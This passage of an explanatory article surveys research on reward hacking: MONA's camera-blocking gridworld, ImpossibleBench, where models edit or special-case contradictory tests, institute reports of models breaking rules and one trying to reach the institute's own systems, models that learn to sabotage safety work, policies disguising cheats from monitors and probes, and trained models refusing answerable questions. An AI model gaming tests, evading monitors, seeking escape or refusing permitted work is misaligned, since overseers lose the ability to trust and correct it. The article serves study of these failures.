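A second experiment used a four-by-four grid, where the policy was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box that went in and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera monitored the hole, and the attempt ended when the camera detected a box going in. The policy could cheat by using one box to block the camera's view and then pushing both boxes into the hole. If the intended route took 10 steps, it would score 0.90, while a cheat that took 20 steps would score 1.80.

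Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on calculations of how well a policy that behaved as intended would do from each position. With these forecasts, a policy trained with MONA learned to push in a single box. MONA also corrected a policy that initially always blocked the camera, in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so it does more than keep a policy from discovering the cheat.

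The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. This made the policy behave as intended less consistently when it looked only one step ahead. To fix this, they had training count the real rewards for a few more steps before relying on the forecast. Even with large errors, they could find a step count at which the policy did well and didn't cheat. If training looked too far ahead, the policy again learned to block the camera.

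A trainer can't easily find that number outside a small grid, because how far ahead training can safely look depends on how many steps the cheat takes. When the researchers changed the task so the policy needed more boxes to block the camera, training could safely look further ahead. A trainer worried about an undiscovered cheat doesn't know how many steps it takes and would have to choose a cautious limit.

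The forecasts in this experiment also came from someone who knew the right answer. The formula behind them subtracted a point for every box after the first, so it already counted the second box as a mistake. In practice, the overseer would have to make forecasts without a formula for the intended behavior.

### An overseer that has to learn

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. One simple model predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behavior, and another predicted how likely it was to be part of the cheat. The difference between the two predictions was used as the approval. The table compares Heath's best run using learned forecasts with the results Farquhar and colleagues released.

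| Training method | Training steps | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | About 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the policy cheated 0 percent of the time, but it also usually failed at the task. Heath points out that a policy that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the 0 percent may reflect a weak training signal instead of good oversight. The policy also had only about 1/650 as much training as the other two. With more, it might have learned the task or learned to cheat. Heath tried most settings with only one random seed.

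The first two rows confirm the original contrast only in a limited sense, because Heath read them from the released data and did not repeat the long training runs. The learned overseer also had an advantage that a real one might lack, because someone has to know what the cheat looks like to train a model that recognizes it. MONA is meant for cheats that the overseer can't detect.

### When results leak back into the forecast

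An overseer might try to improve a forecast by letting someone finish the attempt and looking at the result. In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, fixed model finish the task and used its score as the approval. The policy learned to influence that model with hidden hints. Training gave the policy no incentive to set up a cheat for its own later steps, but it could raise its approval by setting one up for the other model. In the theorem's diagram, a path again led from the action through later states to the approval.

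This rules out measuring progress by continuing an attempt many times, as Setlur and colleagues and others do. The danger is small on a mathematics problem with a known answer, because the policy cannot change the answer key. It is greater when the policy can steer whoever continues the attempt toward a result that scores well for the wrong reason.

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

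| How the overseer gets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Gives no credit for steps that only the policy could build on |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the policy continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful cheat and rate it highly |
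| Finishes the task themselves and uses the result | The action may lead them to complete a cheat without noticing |
| Lets the policy finish the task in a simulation | Rewards any cheat that works in the simulation |
| Lets the policy finish the real task | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that the overseer's prediction of how useful an action will be, assuming the policy continues, will often be the best choice. Overseers can usually evaluate a plan more easily than they can come up with one and carry it out, so they can approve steps they would not have thought of.

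The prediction market shows that a more accurate forecast can be less safe. Traders who bet on the final score make money by predicting it correctly, whether or not the overseer would approve of how the policy achieved it. If they noticed that an action set up a cheat, they would raise their prediction, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the cheat.

### Can an overseer know enough?

Even an honest and careful overseer may not know which steps are useful. Suppose a policy is designing an airplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This could be the right question, but the overseer can't tell without understanding the state of the design almost as well as the policy does.

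The overseer must also rate this question above many others that sound just as sensible, because MONA doesn't reward the policy for whether the airplane gets built. Steps that gather information are especially hard to rate because their value depends on the policy's current hypotheses. In the worst case, the overseer would have to redo much of the project to rate one step properly.

Overseers can improve their forecasts by looking at everything the policy has done so far and having it explain why it proposes a step. They can also spend far more time on a rating during training than would be practical once the system is in use. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could carry out a whole research project to rate an action.

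Mistakes may also do less harm than they seem to, because the overseer gets another chance at the next step. Suppose a policy is booking a restaurant table and the overseer absentmindedly approves a click on the menu. The overseer can then approve going back, and is unlikely to repeat the mistake right away. The policy would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. In the corridor example, the overseer would likewise notice the pacing after a few rounds and correct the forecast.

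This reply is more convincing for booking a table than for designing an airplane, where the overseer may not find out for months that a step was useless. The experiments don't settle the matter, because the ones with language models had only two steps and the longer one used a tiny grid with calculated forecasts.

### Fooling the overseer in a single step

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, since each reply is one step. MONA would not have stopped the language models described earlier from learning to convince people of wrong answers, because they did so within a single answer.

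Asking the policy to explain its steps can make this worse. Explanations earn approval both when they help the overseer see a step's value and when they exaggerate it. Where the overseer can't check the facts, training may gradually favor persuasive explanations, and then false ones.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and prevent single-step cheats more easily than multi-step ones. A policy has fewer ways to mislead the overseer with a single action, and it can't disable the overseer's checks beforehand. They advise trainers to use the largest steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a highly capable system, a safe step might have to be very small, and nobody knows how small.

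A policy could also have long-term goals that its training never rewarded. To predict what the overseer will approve of, it has to predict the consequences of its actions, as the overseer does, and some of those consequences could become goals in themselves. Training would strengthen such goals as long as pursuing them also won approval. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy might then give up approval to pursue them, and a low rating afterward could come too late. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive to cheat that reinforcement learning creates, and can't ensure that a policy has no other reason to cheat.

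### Giving up the surprising successes

MONA also misses good strategies that nobody expects to work. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have discouraged AlphaGo's move 37, which at first looked like a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that learning such a move with MONA would be difficult, if not impossible.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano describes the same dilemma with an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can let it go ahead and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand the argument. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could do.

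The choice between a forecast and the observed result is easy in Go because the rules define winning perfectly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a strange strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a cheat, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy, but the policy can still surprise its overseer with a new idea if it can explain in advance why the idea should work.

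MONA earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how harmful an undetected cheat would be. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, because those systems could do only limited harm and people could probably still notice and correct their cheating.

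They expect monitoring to become less reliable as systems improve, especially if trainers penalize whatever the monitor catches. In their example, an agent trained to make money with a computer discovers that it can extort people by emailing them malware. A scanner catches the malware in its outgoing messages. If the trainer penalizes the agent for these detections in ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

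They therefore see a use for MONA even before systems become far more capable than people. It may be worth its drawbacks when an overseer can't tolerate even rare hidden violations of a safety rule and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

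## When is an honest failure better than a pass obtained the wrong way?

A trainer may have to choose between an attempt that uses the intended method and fails and one that passes by an unwanted method. Suppose a programmer asks a policy to write is_prime, a function that checks whether a whole number is prime. The policy can see the tests, but one of them wrongly requires the function to return false for 7, so no correct program can pass. The example comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). The table compares four hypothetical replies.

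| Reply | Reward if the tests decide | Reward if a judge believes the message | An overseer's likely ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program fitted to the tests, which makes an exception for 7 and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 | 3rd or 4th |
| A sound but incomplete program, with a note that it is too slow for very large numbers | 0 | 0 | 1st or 2nd |
| A plain report that no correct program can pass the test for 7 | 0 | 0 | 1st or 2nd |
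| A broken program, with a false report that it passes every test | 0 | 1 | 3rd or 4th |

Outcome reward gives the fitted program the highest score and the other three the same lower score. Training would therefore reinforce the fitted program and penalize the plain report as much as the false one.

An overseer would probably prefer either honest failure to a pass obtained the wrong way. The sound program needs only a faster method, and the plain report identifies the test the programmer needs to fix. A reply with both the sound program and the report would be better. The fitted program gives more right answers than the broken one, but its flaw is harder to find because the tests don't reveal it.

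### How often do models take the pass?

Zhong and colleagues changed the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass was cheating.

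OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed result and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 percent of the puzzles with a changed result. Some models edited the tests. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, from 92 percent with looser instructions to 1 percent with the strictest. Letting models end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person also reduced cheating. With this option, GPT-5's rate on contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered performance on the original tasks.

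Newer models also cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models had to find hidden strings by hacking into simulated systems. Every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A setup mistake made one task impossible, and a model working on it tried and failed to get into the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service.

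### Does learning to cheat change other behavior?

An undeserved pass can do more harm than letting one bad program through. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, published in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the model learned to cheat pervasively and also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers and frame colleagues. In one test, it received a hidden offer from hackers to free it from its restrictions if it built them a secret way into a system. It declined, but in its reasoning it weighed the chance to escape its safety constraints against the risk of getting caught.

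In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using impossible puzzles like those in *ImpossibleBench*. They averaged ten measures of misbehavior unrelated to the puzzles, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs, well above their starting scores. Models that trained on the same kind of task but never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

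Both teams also tested *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the model still cheated, but it scored about as well on the other measures as models that had never learned to cheat. They describe this as the most reliable of the mitigations that Anthropic tested. The Decoder reports that strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. Perhaps a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to break rules in general, and permission to cheat prevents this because cheating no longer breaks a rule.

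The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. They also tried to prepare a model by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as acceptable. The model then produced favorable descriptions of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the unprepared models, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

Ordinary tests can also miss the remaining misbehavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure programs and 80 percent harmless conversations. The model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when it was told to format its answers like code. Models trained with inoculation prompting could also misbehave when given instructions that resembled the training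 prompt, even harmless ones. The models in these experiments learned from example answers instead of rewards, and the effect was weaker when the model had written the examples itself.

Even when inoculation prompting works, the policy still writes the fitted program. To get the sound program or the plain report instead, the trainer has to change what earns the reward or repair the tests.

### Making it pay to stop

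Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating t in the instructions. With a chance p of being right, a model that answers can expect

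p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is 0 when p equals t, so answering improves the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent.

The rule works only if the check detects wrong answers. The fitted is_prime program always passes, so it earns 1, more than stopping earns at any threshold. If a monitor catches some cheats and the trainer scores those as wrong answers, stopping has a higher expected reward than cheating only when the chance of going undetected is below t. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught between 42 and 65 percent of the cheats on SWE-bench tasks. At a 42 percent detection rate, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to exceed about 1.4 to make stopping the better choice.

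Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained models on Countdown puzzles with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting failure and −1 for a wrong answer. The smaller model rarely admitted failure on its own, so this reward had almost no admissions to reinforce. The researchers therefore added an honest version of each wrong attempt to the group of attempts, with a score of 0. This version kept the reasoning up to the final answer, but replaced the answer with an admission of failure and a summary of how far the model had got.

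| Training | Correct, 8 billion parameters | Failures not admitted | Correct, 14 billion parameters | Failures not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 78.6% |
| Right or wrong only | 64.1% | 99.0% | 56.4% | 95.0% |
| 0 for admitting failure | 62.7% | 99.0% | 68.2% | 23.0% |
| The same, plus rewritten attempts | 61.0% | 7.0% | 67.3% | 1.0% |

The group average limits the risk that rewriting every failure teaches a policy to give up whenever it could fail. If six of eight attempts succeed, the average after adding two rewritten failures is 0.4, so the update discourages admitting failure. If only one succeeds, the average is −0.4 and the update encourages admitting failure. On Sudoku, which they had not trained on, the two models still presented 43 and 36 percent of their failures as solutions, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 50.8 to 44.9 percent.

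### Rewarding a confession

A trainer can also reward honesty separately from the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, OpenAI had a model answer a request and then report what its instructions were and whether it had followed them. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, so a model that cheated could still earn it by admitting the cheat. *Split Personality Training* (2026) says that these confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. But the model already confessed fairly well before this training, so the improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than fewer lies.

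Confessions reveal cheating without making it less rewarding. A policy that writes the fitted program and admits the exception for 7 gets full marks for both the program and the confession, while a policy that simply reports failure gets full marks only for honesty. Subtracting points for admitted cheats would reward hiding them. An overseer can still use confessions to find and repair bad tests.

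Models without such training are less dependable. In AISI's tests, they didn't reliably acknowledge their cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

### Penalizing cheats during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether a monitor can remove the incentive to cheat. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, giving it 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in all ten runs.

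A monitor that is right 90 percent of the time should prevent cheating if its mistakes are random. Cheating earns 3.5 points but loses 3 of them 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.8 on average. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, even with some false alarms. Simulated monitors with random errors discouraged cheating, but real monitors make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

One real monitor was an AI judge that read the code. Most runs still learned to cheat despite its penalties, and the policy gave its cheats more innocent-looking explanations. An explanation followed the code in 29 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent without a monitor. Three other judges not used in training also became less accurate on these programs. Another monitor, a *probe*, checked the model's internal computations for signs of cheating. The policy first found cheats that the probe missed,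 and later its computations changed in ways that made the probe less accurate. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had similarly made shortcuts harder to see.

Light penalties did not stop the cheating, and heavy ones could ruin the policy. Under the heaviest penalty, which rose with the monitor's suspicion score, 40 percent of runs ended with a policy that wrote only wrong programs. When probes are used to detect cheating, Wong and colleagues recommend removing suspicious attempts from training instead of penalizing them. This kept the policy from learning to disguise its internal computations, though the policy could still use cheats that the probe missed.

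Easier problems also reduced cheating. All unmonitored runs learned to cheat when the starting model could solve a fifth of the problems, but 60 percent did when it could solve about half. The rewards may have further encouraged cheating on hard problems, since an honest report without a program would have earned nothing, while a wrong program that compiled would have earned 0.5.

### When stopping pays too well

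Rewarding honest failure may teach the policy to stop trying. Suppose a correct program earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an honest stop earns 0.1. The policy then gets more reward on average by stopping whenever its chance of success is below 10 percent. On a task it solves once in 1,000 attempts, any reward above 0.001 for stopping makes stopping the better choice. A policy that stops immediately also misses the practice that might have raised its chance of success.

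Making the reward for stopping smaller doesn't always help. If one attempt in a group stops and the rest fail, the group-relative update reinforces stopping just as strongly however small the reward is. The size matters once some attempts succeed.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) shows that the size of the penalty for wrong answers can matter a lot. On logic puzzles, a model trained with no penalty almost always answered and was wrong about 15 percent of the time. With a penalty of 10, it was wrong less than 1 percent of the time, and with a penalty of 20, it refused every puzzle. Excessive refusal can be temporary, so the trainer also has to allow time for recovery. With the penalty of 10, the model refused 97 percent of easy puzzles around training step 80 but only 10 percent by step 300, while still refusing more than 95 percent of hard ones.

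A model can even learn to refuse questions it could answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how this happens when answering every question loses points on average. Training makes the model less likely to answer, even on questions where answering would earn points. Once it rarely answers, it gets little evidence that answering them would help. In their experiments, this happened within fewer than ten training steps on some questions. The average reward rose toward 0 as the losses disappeared, so the training curve looked like an improvement.

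One response is to adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the task. *TIAR* (2026) sets it at 1 minus twice the observed success rate. This discourages giving up on easy questions, but if every attempt fails, abstaining earns 1, as much as a right answer. That removes the incentive to look for a first success on tasks the policy has yet to solve.

Another approach is to reward attempts generously at first. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) note that an attempt with probability p of earning a reward r is worth more on average than a guaranteed reward b if p × r is greater than b. Practice can raise p, so they suggest starting with a high r and lowering it once the policy succeeds more often. They tested this on logic problems where the policy could collect a guaranteed reward for a false claim or try to prove the claim false. When r started high, the policy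 chose the honest verdict at least 67 percent of the time in three runs. With the lower r from the beginning, it did so at most 47 percent of the time.

If the reward for finding faults is too high, models may instead report faults that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two models to judge programs. The models earned b for calling any program correct, and r for calling it buggy if they gave an input on which it failed. When p × r was three times b, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, although they earned nothing for doing so. Similarly, a policy that earns a lot for reporting broken tests might start to report good ones as broken. The trainer can watch for this by including tasks known to have a solution.

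Che and colleagues don't reward refusals. Their policy always answers and states how confident it is, and the overseer decides afterward which answers to use. The reward for the stated confidence c is 1 − (result − c)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that submits a failing program gets 0.96 if it gave the program a 20 percent chance of passing and 0.19 if it gave it 90 percent. Right answers get an additional reward, so the policy doesn't gain by failing on purpose and predicting the failure. In the is_prime example, this would favor a sound program with an honest warning over a false report of success. The fitted program would still get the highest reward, because it passes the tests and the policy can be fully confident that it will.
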